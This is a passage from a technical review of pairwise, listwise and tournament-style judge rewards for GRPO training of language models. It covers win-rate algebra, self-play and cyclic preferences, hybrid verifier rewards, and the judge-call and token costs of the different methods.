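| E | 0.24 | −1 | −1 | −0.16 | −0.22 | −0.10 |
| F | −0.71 | −1 | −1 | −0.16 | −0.65 | −0.80 |
| G | −1.18 | −1 | −1 | −1.44 | −1.09 | −0.99 |
| H | −1.65 | −1 | −1 | −1.44 | −1.53 | −1.18 |

All six methods discourage F, G and H and encourage B and C. The results differ in the middle of the group, where three methods encourage D and the other three discourage it. A's advantage ranges from the largest in the group to a negative value, depending on the method.

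### Ranking the group in one call

Jia, Zhang and Jiang, who trained models to answer questions about images, convert the tiers from their listwise judge into win rates. If $b_i$ rollouts are in lower tiers than rollout $i$, and $c_i$ others share its tier, then among $n$ ranked rollouts its score is

$$s_i = \frac{b_i + \frac{1}{2}c_i}{n-1}$$

Suppose the judge puts A and B in the top tier, C, D and E in the middle tier, and F, G and H in the bottom tier. If a tie counts as half a win, A and B each have a win rate of 6.5/7, or 0.93, the middle three each have 0.57, and the bottom three each have 0.14. Comparing every pair would give the same win rates if each verdict matched these tiers.

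A single ranking can't contradict itself, so the judge can't make an isolated mistake about A and E. If it puts E above A, it must also put E above, or A below, each of B, C and D, which belong between them. Seeing the whole group may make the judge less likely to make this mistake, but if it does, the mistake affects more rollouts. The judge also has to compare eight answers at once, and there is no second verdict to check its ranking against.

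### Storing earlier answers

Most of these methods discard their verdicts after each step. *RankBuffer* (2026) describes a method that stores a short list of answers to each prompt, in order of quality, and reuses it the next time the prompt comes up. The judge receives this list with one new rollout and places the rollout in the order. It then makes a listwise ranking of the rollouts that fall between the same two stored answers.

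With the four references from the earlier example, A, B and C land in one interval, D, E and F in the next, and G and H in another. The judge ranks each of these small sets, and the method joins the results into a complete order. If $q_i$ is a rollout's position, counting from 0 for the worst, its reward is

$$r_i = -1 + \frac{2q_i}{G-1}$$

This separates A, B and C, which the share of references beaten could not do. It also keeps A and E apart, so the judge never compares them and can't put them in the wrong order. However, the later ranking can't correct a rollout placed in the wrong interval. If the first step puts E in the same interval as A, B and C, E finishes ahead of D even if the judge would prefer D in a direct comparison. The rewards also form a strict order, so near-identical rollouts get different rewards.

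The stored list changes during training. If any rollouts land above the top answer or below the bottom one, the method adds the most extreme of them to the list. If three or more rollouts land in the same interval, it adds the middle one, so in the example B and E would join the list. It removes an interior answer if no rollouts have landed next to it for several passes through the data.

Updating a stored list of reference answers is a compromise between using fixed references and using opponents from the current group. The list can improve before the policy surpasses it, but most of it stays the same from one pass to the next. The evidence on whether updating helps is mixed. When the list started with answers by other models, updating raised the average score on four benchmarks from 55.0 to 57.3. When it started with the policy's own first rollouts, updating lowered the score from 56.5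 to 55.3. Perhaps references near the policy's own level stay useful long enough that they don't need replacing within four passes. Storing answers saves work only if the same prompts come up repeatedly.

### Comparing one criterion at a time

A single verdict on a pair of rollouts doesn't show why one won. *MatrixReward* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has the judge compare every pair separately on each criterion in a rubric. The results form a matrix whose entry $M_{ik}$ is the win rate of rollout $i$ on criterion $k$.

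The method then gives a criterion more weight if it separates the current rollouts well and less if it ranks them much as another criterion does. This part of the weight is zero if all the rollouts tie on the criterion. The method combines it with the importance that the rubric's author gave the criterion, so that a minor criterion doesn't dominate just because the rollouts differ on it.

To get a single reward, the method imagines two extreme rollouts. One has the best result in the group on every criterion and the other has the worst. If $D_i^{+}$ and $D_i^{-}$ are the distances from rollout $i$ to these two after weighting, its reward is

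$$r_i = \frac{D_i^{-}}{D_i^{+} + D_i^{-}}$$

This differs from averaging the win rates. In a simple example, two criteria have equal weight, their columns have the same scale, and the best and worst win rates on each are 1 and 0.

| Win rates on the two criteria | Average | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 and 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 and 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

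Among good rollouts, the reward favours those that do well on both criteria, and among weak ones, those with at least one strength. The first preference is easy to defend, but it is less obvious that a weak answer should get extra credit for being uneven. Shen and colleagues found that training with the distance-based reward gave a score of 63.0 on their four benchmarks, compared with 59.8 for a weighted average.

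Comparing outputs on each criterion separately still loses the size of the differences between them. In the earlier preference cycle, each of the three stories came first on one criterion, second on another and last on the third. With equal weights, all three get a reward of 0.5, even though one had the highest total marks.

### Adding comparisons to a verifier

For some tasks, a program can check the outcome but can't tell a careful solution from a lucky one. A judge's comparisons can then supply a second part of the reward. The main risk is that the judge's preference might outweigh a correct result.

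Jia, Zhang and Jiang subtract the mean from the scores above before adding them to the verifier's reward, so the ranking only redistributes reward among the correct rollouts. Even the worst correct rollout gets at least 0.5, while a wrong one gets 0.

*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao et al., 2026) applies comparisons to software agents, which edit a code repository to fix a reported problem. A test suite decides whether each attempt passes. The method, Behavioral Self-Rewarding, then compares only attempts with the same result. The policy acts as the judge and reads shortened records of two attempts, along with a known correct fix that it didn't have when making the attempts. It judges failed attempts on progress, such as searching the right files or making plausible edits, and successful ones on efficiency, targeted changes and proper checking.

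Each verdict names a winner and says whether the preference is slight, clear or strong. A Bradley–Terry model, weighted by these strengths, turns the verdicts into scores. The method sets scores near the average to zero, so that small differences have no effect, and rescales the rest to values $q_i$ between −1 and 1. The rewards are

$$R_i = \begin{cases} 1 + a_1 q_i & \text{if the attempt passes} \\ a_0 q_i & \text{if it fails} \end{cases} \qquad \text{with } a_0 + a_1 < 1$$

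The condition ensures that every passing attempt gets a higher reward than every failing one. In their main experiments, Wu and colleagues refined only the failures, with $a_0 = 0.15$ and $a_1 = 0$.

Suppose two of eight attempts pass and get a reward of 1, while comparisons give the six failures rewards of 0.15, 0.05, 0, 0, −0.05 and −0.15. Under GRPO, each pass has an advantage of 1.70, the best failure has −0.23 and the worst has −0.91. Without the comparisons, each failure would have −0.58. Training with the comparisons still favours the passes but discourages the better failures less.

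But if all eight attempts fail, the limit of 0.15 no longer keeps the judge's influence small. With rewards of 0.15, 0.05, four zeros, −0.05 and −0.15, the standard deviation is only 0.079, and dividing by it gives the best failure an advantage of 1.90, more than a passing attempt got in the mixed group. Wu and colleagues also describe a rule that subtracts the average reward of the other attempts without dividing by the standard deviation. That rule would give the best failure an advantage of only 0.17, so the judge's influence would stay small.

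*Reasoning Arena* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses only the verifier's reward when a group of rollouts has both right and wrong answers. When the verifier gives every rollout in the group the same reward, a judge compares their reasoning in a tournament that runs while the rollouts are still arriving. The judge compares each new rollout with the current best, median and worst.

Win rates would be misleading here because the opponents differ in strength. A rollout that beat one of three strong opponents has the same win rate as one that beat one of three weak opponents. Zhou and colleagues therefore fit a Bradley–Terry model, which accounts for the opponents' strength, and scale its estimates to between 0 and 1. The model matters mainly for incomplete schedules like this one, because it produces the same order as the win rates when every pair has met equally often.

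If every answer in a group is right, this approach gives some of them a negative advantage because their reasoning has gaps, and if every answer is wrong, it reinforces the most sensible ones. Both effects are intended, but they depend entirely on the judge because the verifier gives every answer in such a group the same score.

### Use by companies

Many of these methods come from companies that train their own models. Researchers at Alibaba worked on *ArenaRL*, *Writing-Zero*, *SERL* and *MatrixReward*, and tested *ArenaRL* on business data from Amap, the company's map service. *Tournament-GRPO* has authors at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company. *Reasoning Arena* comes from Mistral AI and the University of Cambridge. Its experiments used an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model and training data the company had assembled for that model family.

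Most of the published experiments used models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. These experiments show that companies are developing comparison rewards, but are weak evidence about how those companies train their largest models, where judge calls and long rollouts may impose different limits.

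## What training on win rates optimises

Reinforcement learning normally tries to raise the average reward. When the reward is the all-pairs win rate, a group's average stays at one-half throughout training, but policies still improve. Yang and colleagues, who designed the repeated knockouts, also trained a policy on all-pairs win rates. Its score on Deep Research Bench, a test of long research reports, rose from 32.1 to 46.3 after one pass through the data and to 50.6 after two.

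The explanation is that GRPO does not follow the gradient of the average reward when one rollout can affect another's reward.

### How a rollout affects its group

Gao and colleagues separate two quantities. The first, $\text{own}(y)$, is the reward that an answer $y$ can expect when the current policy writes the other $G-1$ answers. The second, $\text{ext}(y)$, is the total reward that those other answers can expect when $y$ is in their group. Without the division by the standard deviation, GRPO's advantage is

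$$r_i - \mu = \frac{G-1}{G}\left(r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j\right)$$

Averaged over all the groups in which $y$ might appear, the bracket becomes

$$\text{own}(y) - \frac{1}{G-1}\,\text{ext}(y)$$

With pointwise scores, an answer can't change the scores of the others, so $\text{ext}(y)$ is the same for every $y$ and has no effect on training. When rewards depend on the group, an algorithm would have to optimise $\text{own}(y) + \text{ext}(y)$ to raise the group's total reward. GRPO gives the second term a weight of $-1/(G-1)$ instead of 1, so a rollout gets credit for lowering the rewards of the others in its group.

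Win rates in a group always add up to $G/2$, so whatever one rollout gains, the others lose. This means that $\text{ext}(y) = G/2 - \text{own}(y)$, and the bracket simplifies to

$$\frac{G}{G-1}\left(\text{own}(y) - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

The two effects sum to $G/2$ for every answer, so the average can't rise. But the combination that GRPO uses differs between answers. Here $\text{own}(y)$ is the chance that $y$ beats a fresh answer from the current policy, counting a tie as half a win. GRPO therefore encourages answers with $\text{own}(y) > 1/2$ and discourages the rest.

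The factor $G/(G-1)$ cancels the $(G-1)/G$ in front of the bracket, so it has no effect when win rates are the only reward. If the judge ranks every group strictly, dividing by the standard deviation does not change the direction either, because all groups have the same spread. Ties and cycles change the spread, so the division gives some groups more influence than the formula implies.

Suppose there are only two possible answers, one good and one bad, and the judge always prefers the good one and declares a tie between two copies of the same answer.

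| Share of good answers | Win rate of a good answer | Win rate of a bad answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

The good answer leads by 0.5 in every row. Replacing one bad answer with a good one in a group of four therefore raises the reward for that answer by 0.5. Each of the other three answers scores half a point less in one of its three comparisons, so its reward falls by 1/6. Together they lose 0.5, which leaves the group's total reward unchanged. In GRPO's bracket the difference is $0.5 + 0.5/3 = 0.67$, or 4/3 of 0.5, as the formula predicts. The policy keeps moving towards the good answer, although the reward for writing it falls from 0.95 to 0.55 as it becomes common.

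The result depends on each comparison awarding one point in total. In the all-pairs version of *ArenaRL*, a tie awards no points, so fewer ties raise the group's total. With more than two rollouts, training then also favours answers that the judge can tell apart from the rest.

### Self-play

Yu reaches the same result from the other direction, proving that the expected update is the gradient of the win rate against a frozen copy of the current policy. Each update changes the policy, so the next step uses a new copy. This is self-play, the method game-playing programs use to improve by competing against themselves.

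Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) proposed this reward for simulated robots in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They describe it as a reward model that changes with the policy, and as a curriculum, because the policy is always compared with opponents at its own level. Their practical version compares each new trajectory with a queue of 10 to 100 recent ones. This works when every trajectory attempts the same task, but a language model's answers to different prompts can't usefully be compared, so the model has to produce several answers to each prompt.

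Gao and colleagues call the process a zero-sum tournament, but they class win rates used alone as harmless. Their main experiments concern diversity rewards. A diversity bonus rewards both answers when two differ, so each rollout raises the other's reward, and GRPO's negative weight on the other's reward counts this against it. With two rollouts per prompt, the bonus disappears. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model to match the spread of people's answers to survey questions. GRPO with G = 2 raised the squared error from 0.20 to 0.49 because the policy settled on the majority answer, while a corrected version lowered it to 0.08. Their claim about win rates rests on algebra and a numerical check on small examples in which they enumerated every possible group. They did not train a language model on a judge's win rates.

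### When the judge is consistent

If the judge's verdicts follow the Bradley–Terry model, a better answer always has a higher expected win rate, and so a higher expected reward, than a worse one, whatever the policy currently writes. Yu proves that, among simple policies that choose from a fixed list of answers, only those that always choose a best answer are stable. Under any other policy, a small shift towards a better answer will grow.

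Even when training is stable, the best answer can become less likely for a while. Suppose the policy writes the best answer 2% of the time, a middling one 68% and a poor one 30%. The middling answer wins 64% of its comparisons and appears so often that it receives most of the upward push. In Yu's simple model, it at first becomes more likely at the expense of both the best answer and the poor one. Yu found such temporary declines in 3.2% of 200,000 random cases. Pointwise scores of 3, 2 and 1 would have the same effect in this example, so pairwise comparison isn't the cause.

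Win rates also reflect how often an answer wins but not by how much. In another of Yu's examples, a safe option always earns 0, while a risky one earns 1 nine times out of ten and −20 otherwise. The risky option loses 1.1 on average but wins 90% of its comparisons with the safe one, so training on win rates favours it. An agent trained this way could learn a shortcut that usually saves a step but occasionally deletes the user's files. Pointwise scores don't prevent this if GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which shrinks the rare −20 to an ordinary-sized penalty. In Yu's test, GRPO with this division chose the risky option in all 20 runs, and only the version without it chose the safe one.

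A judge's mistakes change the update less if they occur mainly between close answers, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes they do, because comparisons between clearly different answers then keep almost their full weight. If the judge instead reverses 25% of all verdicts at random, the expected update shrinks by half but the noise does not. In Yu's experiments, random reversals at that rate made training collapse, while the same number of mistakes concentrated among near-ties hardly affected it.

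### When preferences form a cycle

If the judge prefers story X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, no story has a lasting advantage. Suppose the policy writes X 60% of the time and each of the others 20%. The expected win rates are 0.5 for X, 0.3 for Y and 0.7 for Z, so Z gains most. Once Z is common, Y does best, and once Y is common, X does best. The policy can keep cycling through the three stories without improving.

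No objective can describe training that brings a policy back to its starting point. If every small step raised some measure of the policy's quality, the same policy would have to score higher on its return than it did at the start, which is impossible. Gao and colleagues prove the general result by showing that win–loss rewards contribute a rotation to the update. By their test, even Bradley–Terry win rates don't give the exact gradient of any function when there are three or more possible answers of different quality. Under Bradley–Terry, however, the order of the answers by expected reward stays fixed, while under cyclic preferences it depends on what the policy currently writes.

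Swamy and colleagues prove that, even when preferences are cyclic, the average of all the policies produced during training approaches a mixture that no other policy beats more than half the time. The guarantee does not extend to individual policies. When the researchers trained a simulated four-legged robot on deliberately cyclic preferences about where it should finish, its final position moved in full circles, and only the average matched the expected solution.

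A developer usually wants to release the last policy from training, not an average of all the policies along the way. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) points out that the latest policy tends to oscillate around the solution, and *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) notes that averaging would mean storing and running every earlier language model. Both propose algorithms in which the last policy itself converges. When preferences form a true cycle, though, the solution is still a mixture of answers. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, consider this randomness undesirable where users need consistent answers. In their alternative, one policy commits to an answer, and a second policy sees that answer and tries to improve on it.

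It is hard to judge how often rotation affects language models. The robot's preferences were cyclic by design, whereas most measured cycle rates for language-model judges were below 10%. Many of those cycles may be random errors, which don't push the policy in a consistent circle.

### Training against a fixed opponent

Self-play is not the only option. If every rollout meets the same fixed reference answers, $\text{ext}(y)$ is constant, as with pointwise scores, and training has an ordinary objective, which *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) writes as

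$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[P(y \text{ beats } y')\big] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $y$ comes from the policy $\pi$ and $y'$ from a fixed policy. The last term penalises movement away from a reference model. The average reward can now rise, and cycles no longer matter, as Zhang and colleagues, who developed PROSPER, note. But the policy learns only to beat that opponent. In the cycle above, if the reference is always Y, training will favour X even though Z beats X.

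The signal also fades as the policy improves. The table assumes Bradley–Terry verdicts and a group of eight rollouts.

| Policy's lead over the reference | Chance that a rollout wins | Chance for one that is 0.5 better | Chance that all eight win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 62% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 88% | 92% | 36% |
| 4 | 98% | 99% | 86% |

The eight rollouts here are equally good, except in the third column, where one is better. By the last row, the judge would give all eight rollouts the same verdict in 86% of such groups, so those groups would produce no update. If the judge compared the rollouts with each other, the better one would still win 62% of the time, however far the policy had moved ahead of the reference.

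*A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025) presents the fading as a benefit because it stops the policy from over-optimising prompts it already handles well. That method uses Proximal Policy Optimization. GRPO, by contrast, divides by the standard deviation, which would enlarge the small differences again until the verdicts are all the same.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a production model trained with GRPO, using a judge that compares each rollout with a reference answer to the same prompt. The developers first used the judge's probabilities as rewards, but these saturated, giving nearly the maximum reward for small or nonexistent improvements. They switched to a five-level verdict, from strongly against the rollout to strongly in favour. They also kept the two answers in the same order for every rollout in a group, so that a constant position bias would cancel when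 GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward.

### Reading the training curve

Rewards from within the group can't show progress, so Yang and colleagues use the training reward only to confirm that the calculation is working normally, and they measure progress with a separate test. The training reward could not have shown that one of their policies, trained on three repeated knockouts with heats of two, fell from 52.3 on the test after the first pass through the data to 47.8 after the second.

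*Beam* tracked Elo ratings in a separate set of comparisons. The ratings rose throughout the final run, but in an earlier version of the training they peaked early and then collapsed. The comparisons predicted a 56.5% win rate for the final model against a rival, GLM 5.2, and human raters preferred the final model 56.3% of the time.

Comparing the policy with its earlier checkpoints takes less compute, but a win over the last checkpoint doesn't guarantee a win over an older one if preferences form cycles. Keeping a few old checkpoints as permanent opponents would help detect such cycles.

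### Winners in a bad group

A relative reward always favours some rollouts over others unless they all tie. If all eight answers to a medical question recommend a dangerous dose, the best-written one still gets a positive advantage. This also happens when GRPO uses pointwise scores, because it subtracts the group's mean. *CoRPO* (2025) shows that a failed attempt gets a positive advantage whenever it scores above the group's average, which is common early in training and on hard tasks. But a pointwise score of 2 out of 10 still shows that the answer failed, which a win rate of 0.9 doesn't, so a developer using pointwise scores can discard the group or set a minimum score.

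*CoRPO* holds that a failed attempt should never get a positive signal. That seems too strict for tasks where progress comes in stages, because rewarding the least bad failure can lead the policy towards its first success. Wu and colleagues, who trained the software agents, rank failed attempts for this reason. Ranking them works only if the judge can tell which failure is closer to success. Policies that Yu trained for the lunar lander on a language model's comparisons alone landed far less often than policies trained on correct comparisons. Yu attributes this to failures of nearly equal quality, which dominate early training and which the judge ordered little better than chance.

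Forcing the judge to pick winners makes the problem worse. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), a report on a model for Indian languages, describes a forced ranking of 16 rollouts that guarantees reward differences within every group, even when all 16 answers are equally bad.

### Adding an absolute reward

The usual remedy is to add a reward for meeting a requirement that doesn't depend on the other rollouts, such as correct formatting, safety or a right answer. The developer then has to decide how large this reward should be relative to the win rate. If a correct answer earns a bonus of 0.5 on top of its win rate, a wrong answer that wins 90% of its comparisons gets 0.9, while a correct one that wins 30% gets only 0.8. The bonus must be greater than 1 to ensure that every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one.

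Before any division by the standard deviation, the factor $G/(G-1)$ raises the weight of a win rate relative to a pointwise bonus. The win rate counts for 8/7 of its nominal weight when the group size G is 8, and for twice its nominal weight when G is 2. A developer who reduces the group size to save judge calls therefore also gives more weight to the judge's preferences, unless they increase the bonus to match.

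However, no fixed bonus controls the balance in every group, because the bonus cancels when the rollouts are all correct or all wrong. *EFRame* (2025) warns that when all are wrong, an answer can gain a positive advantage just for being shorter.

Niu, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Absolute to Relative*, add a limited bonus for rank to a correctness score $s_i$:

$$r_i = s_i + \tau \tanh\left(\frac{\rho_{\max}}{\rho_i} - 1\right)$$

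Here $\rho_i$ is the rollout's rank, with 1 for the best, $\rho_{\max}$ is the lowest rank and $\tau$ sets the size of the bonus. Before applying the formula, the method places all correct answers above all wrong ones and shorter correct answers above longer ones. Among correct answers, the ranking model's preference therefore matters only when the lengths are similar. The bonus barely differs among the top ranks. With eight ranks, the first three get 1.00, 0.995 and 0.93 times $\tau$, while the fifth gets 0.54 times $\tau$ and the last gets nothing.

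Niu and colleagues also limit how negative a correct answer's advantage can be, so that training doesn't strongly discourage a correct answer for being the weakest in a good group. On maths and logic problems, this mixed reward did slightly better than one based on ranks alone. The rank-only reward still put correct answers first, but the gap between the worst correct answer and the best wrong one was no larger than between any other neighbours in the ranking.

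The form of an absolute reward can matter as much as its size. The developers of the Indian-language model tried three ways to control how long it reasoned while the judge ranked its answers. When they rewarded the shortest reasoning, the policy stopped reasoning. A reward that fell off on both sides of a target length shortened the reasoning by 60%, but the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, fell by more than 25 points. They settled on a one-sided penalty, which preserved the judged quality without drawing the policy towards an artificial target.

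## What each method costs

Scoring takes one call per rollout, while comparing can take between one and nearly two thousand calls per group. The table gives the number of judge calls for one group, where $m$ is the number of fixed references and $M$ is the number of repeated knockouts. The last column gives the total number of answers the judge reads, because a call with two answers takes more work than a call with one.

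| Method | Calls | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 32 | Answers read, G = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ranking of the whole group | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| One overall score per rollout | G | 8 | 16 | 32 | 8 |
| A separate score on each of four criteria | 4G | 32 | 64 | 128 | 32 |
| One reference from the group | G − 1 | 7 | 15 | 31 | 14 |
| Fixed references | mG | 8m | 16m | 32m | 16m |
| Knockouts, heats of two | M(G − 1) | 7M | 15M | 31M | 14M |
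| Knockouts, heats of four | M(G/2 − 1) | 3M | 7M | 15M | 12M |
| Seeded elimination | 2(G − 1) | 14 | 30 | 62 | 28 |
| Seeded elimination, both orders | 4(G − 1) | 28 | 60 | 124 | 56 |
| All pairs | G(G − 1)/2 | 28 | 120 | 496 | 56 |
| All pairs, both orders | G(G − 1) | 56 | 240 | 992 | 112 |
| All pairs on each of four criteria | 2G(G − 1) | 112 | 480 | 1,984 | 224 |

Raising G from 8 to 32 multiplies the calls for scoring by 4 and those for judging all pairs by almost 18. In small groups, however, methods that avoid comparing every pair may not reduce the number of calls. Seeded elimination in both orders takes 28 calls when G = 8, the same as judging all pairs once, and takes fewer only in larger groups. Using $m$ fixed references takes more calls than judging all pairs once when $m$ exceeds (G − 1)/2, so four references are already too many to reduce calls in a group of eight.

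*RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained a judge that ranks a whole group in one call. The paper describes pairwise comparison as computationally infeasible for the long lists in its benchmark, a total of 31,806 pairs. That seems too strong, since the all-pairs baseline in *RankBuffer* made more than three times that many calls in one small training run.

### Calls and tokens

A listwise judge needs only one call, but Yu and colleagues point out that its token count still grows in proportion to the size of the group. Ranking 32 research reports of 5,000 tokens each requires a prompt of at least 160,000 tokens.

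*RankBuffer*, which places each rollout in a stored list of earlier answers, reports how many calls and tokens several methods used. Each run made four passes through 1,000 prompts with G = 8, for a total of 4,000 groups.

| Method | Calls (thousands) | Calls per group | Tokens (millions) | Tokens per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 31.4 | 7.8 | 25.0 | 798 |
| A score on each criterion | 144.2 | 36.1 | 86.9 | 603 |
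| Stored list | 36.9 | 9.2 | 88.8 | 2,410 |
| Seeded elimination, both orders | 101.4 | 25.3 | 154.9 | 1,528 |
| Three knockouts | 84.0 | 21.0 | 157.3 | 1,873 |
| All pairs, rewards from ranks | 103.0 | 25.8 | 188.3 | 1,827 |
| All pairs, rewards from wins | 104.0 | 26.0 | 200.8 | 1,930 |

Some call counts are lower than the formulas give, partly because they exclude failed calls. Another baseline compared every rollout with seven fixed references and made 218,900 calls, about twice as many as comparing all pairs.

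The stored list takes 17% more calls than a single overall score but uses 3.5 times as many tokens, because every call that places a rollout includes the stored answers. The number of stored answers grew from four to an average of 7.5 during training. Freezing the list after the first pass reduced token use to 68.0 million and left the number of calls almost unchanged.

Token counts can also overstate the computation required. The placement prompt puts the stored answers before the new rollout, so a server that caches the beginning of a prompt could process those answers once per group instead of eight times.

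A method's token use also seems to depend on how long an answer it teaches the policy to write. A judge call with two answers should use less than twice as many tokens as a call with one, because the question and rubric appear only once, but in the all-pairs runs it used 2.3 to 2.4 times as many. Unless the judge wrote longer verdicts, the policies trained on these comparisons probably wrote longer answers than the policy trained on scores.

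Shen and colleagues, who compare rollouts one criterion at a time, measured token use over 7,680 groups. Comparing all pairs separately on each criterion used 2.00 billion tokens. Asking for the verdicts on all criteria in one call per pair reduced this to 0.52 billion, with a small loss in quality. Giving each rollout one overall score used 0.07 billion. The first method made 14 times as many calls as the last and used nearly 30 times as many tokens.

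Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, paid $14.53 for 4.11 million tokens of verdicts from GPT-4o, or about $3.50 per million. At that price, judging would have cost roughly $90 for the single-score run in the table, $670 for the cheaper all-pairs run and $7,000 for Shen and colleagues' most expensive run. These runs used open models, so the developers paid for hardware instead.

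### A gap in training time that calls don't explain

Yang and colleagues, who designed the repeated knockouts, also timed their training runs. Their policy searches the web and writes research reports.

| Method | Stated calls per group | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring, average of five variants | 8 | 11.48 hours |
| One knockout | 7 | 59.65 hours |
| Two knockouts | 14 | 62.91 hours |
| Three knockouts | 21 | 67.77 hours |
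| Four knockouts | 28 | 73.05 hours |
| All pairs | 28 | 88.59 hours |

Training with one knockout tournament took five times as long as training with scores, although it used fewer calls to the judge. Yang and colleagues don't explain the difference, but their figures rule out most of the obvious causes.

The number of calls can't explain the difference in time. Three of the five scoring variants score each of a rubric's five to seven criteria separately, so they need 40 to 56 calls per group. This makes the average for scoring between 27 and 37 calls, not 8. Comparing all pairs takes about as many calls but eight times as long. Each additional knockout also adds only three to five hours, and extrapolating to no knockouts leaves about 55 hours.

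Longer prompts don't explain the gap either. Seven knockout calls, with two reports each, contain 14 reports, fewer than the judge read on average when scoring. The judge also didn't spend the time reasoning, because every prompt asked for only a verdict or score.

Waiting between rounds does not appear to be the main cause of the delay. Knockouts must run their rounds in sequence, because the second round compares the winners of the first. Comparing all pairs involves no such waiting, since no comparison depends on another, but it took 15.5 hours longer than four knockouts with the same number of calls.

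The most likely remaining causes of the slower comparison runs are longer rollouts and differences in hardware use. If training with comparisons led the policy to write longer reports or search more often, sampling, judging and updating would all have taken longer. Alternatively, the judge may have had fewer processors or handled fewer requests at once in the comparison runs. The timings are fair evidence that a few knockouts are faster than comparing all pairs, but weak evidence that comparing is inherently five times as slow as scoring.

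The choice of tournament can still make a large difference to the compute used over a full run. Yang and colleagues used about 1,700 to 3,600 GPU-hours, or roughly nine to 19 days on eight GPUs, depending on the configuration.

### Judging as a share of training

When answers are short and many judge calls can run at once, most of the judging can happen during rollout generation and policy updates, without lengthening training.

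Xie and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on science questions, with four answers per question and at most 1,536 tokens per answer. They compared two pointwise judges. One was an 8-billion-parameter model that wrote a verdict on each criterion. The other was a 1.7-billion-parameter model with a small classifier that predicted the verdicts from the model's internal activations.

| Judge | Total judge time | Length of the training run |
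|---|---|---|
| 1.7B with classifier | 2.33 hours | 8.9 hours |
| 8B writing verdicts | 24.98 hours | 11.2 hours |

The larger judge's total judge time exceeds the length of its run because the total includes calls that ran in parallel. It used 10.7 times as much judge time as the smaller judge, but its run took only 26% longer.

Neither judge compared answers, but the result suggests that comparing could be practical in a similar setting. With G = 4, judging all pairs takes six calls, and the judge reads 12 answers instead of four. That is a much smaller increase than the one Xie and colleagues tested. With G = 32, judging all pairs would require 31 times as much reading as scoring, and spare judge capacity would probably run out.

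For long agent trajectories, judging could take a larger or smaller share of the total time. Rollouts take longer because the policy has to wait for its tools, which reduces judging's share, but the judge may also have much more to read. In the trip-planning experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the pointwise judge scores only the final answer, while the pairwise judge also reads the reasoning and tool calls. The pairwise judge also reads each trajectory more often, an average of seven times with seeded elimination in both orders, and the extra text makes each reading longer.

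Yang and colleagues' timings suggest that judging can take up most of the training time. Their scoring runs took 11.48 hours in total, including rollouts and updates. If rollouts took equally long in every run, judging accounted for at least 77 of the 88.59 hours with all pairs, or 87%. The share is smaller if the comparison runs produced longer rollouts. Their judge was also unusually large, with 72 billion parameters to the policy's 7 billion, so a smaller judge could change the result considerably.

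Scheduling matters more for agents because some trajectories finish long before others. A pointwise judge can score each one as it arrives, and an all-pairs judge can start once two have finished. A seeded bracket can't assign seeds until the slowest trajectory finishes, and then it needs three more rounds in sequence for G = 8 or five for G = 32.

### Spending the same budget on scores

For G = 8, comparing all pairs takes 28 calls, enough to score every rollout three or four times. At the token rates in *RankBuffer*'s runs, however, comparing all pairs uses as many tokens as giving every rollout seven or eight overall scores.

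The earlier noise model, with a quality gap of 0.5 and independent noise of 1 in each score, gives an idea of which use is better. Suppose that a comparison returns a graded margin with noise $\sigma_c$, and that the developer averages each rollout's margins over all its opponents. The noise that remains in the estimated difference between two rollouts is

$$\text{all pairs: } \sigma_c\sqrt{\frac{2}{G}} \qquad\qquad k \text{ scores per rollout: } \sqrt{\frac{2}{k}}$$

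| Use of the budget | Remaining noise | Chance of the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 scores per rollout (equal calls) | 0.76 | 75% |
| 7.5 scores per rollout (equal tokens) | 0.52 | 83% |
| All pairs, noise of 1.41 per comparison | 0.71 | 76% |
| All pairs, noise of 1.00 per comparison | 0.50 | 84% |
| All pairs, noise of 0.50 per comparison | 0.25 | 98% |

Comparing all pairs matches repeated scoring at an equal number of calls, even with a comparison noise of 1.41, the level at which seeing both answers brings no benefit, because each call assesses two answers. For it to match repeated scoring at equal tokens, the comparison noise has to fall to about 1, which happens if half the variance in each score comes from a standard that both answers share. Verdicts that name only a winner carry less information than margins, so they would need to be even more accurate.

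The model leaves out a practical problem with repeated scoring. Yang and colleagues, Shen and colleagues and *RankBuffer* all set their judges to choose the most likely output, so a second score from the same prompt would almost always equal the first. A developer could sample scores at random instead, but if the judge answers without reasoning, the expected score gives the average of unlimited samples in one call. Extra calls are then useful only if they change something, such as the wording of the prompt, the judge model or the amount of reasoning.

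None of these three studies set out to give scoring and comparing the same budget, though some of their runs came close by accident:

- Yang and colleagues' criterion-by-criterion scoring used more calls than all pairs. After two passes through the data, the best variant did about as well as all pairs, but it also changed how the optimiser combined the criteria.
- In *RankBuffer*, scoring each criterion used almost as many tokens as the stored list. The resulting policy did worse than one trained on a single overall score, so the extra calls were not well spent.
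- Shen and colleagues tried a pointwise version of their method that scores three to five criteria per rollout. With a separate call for each score, that is 24 to 40 calls per group, close to the 28 for all pairs. It finished behind the strongest all-pairs baseline.

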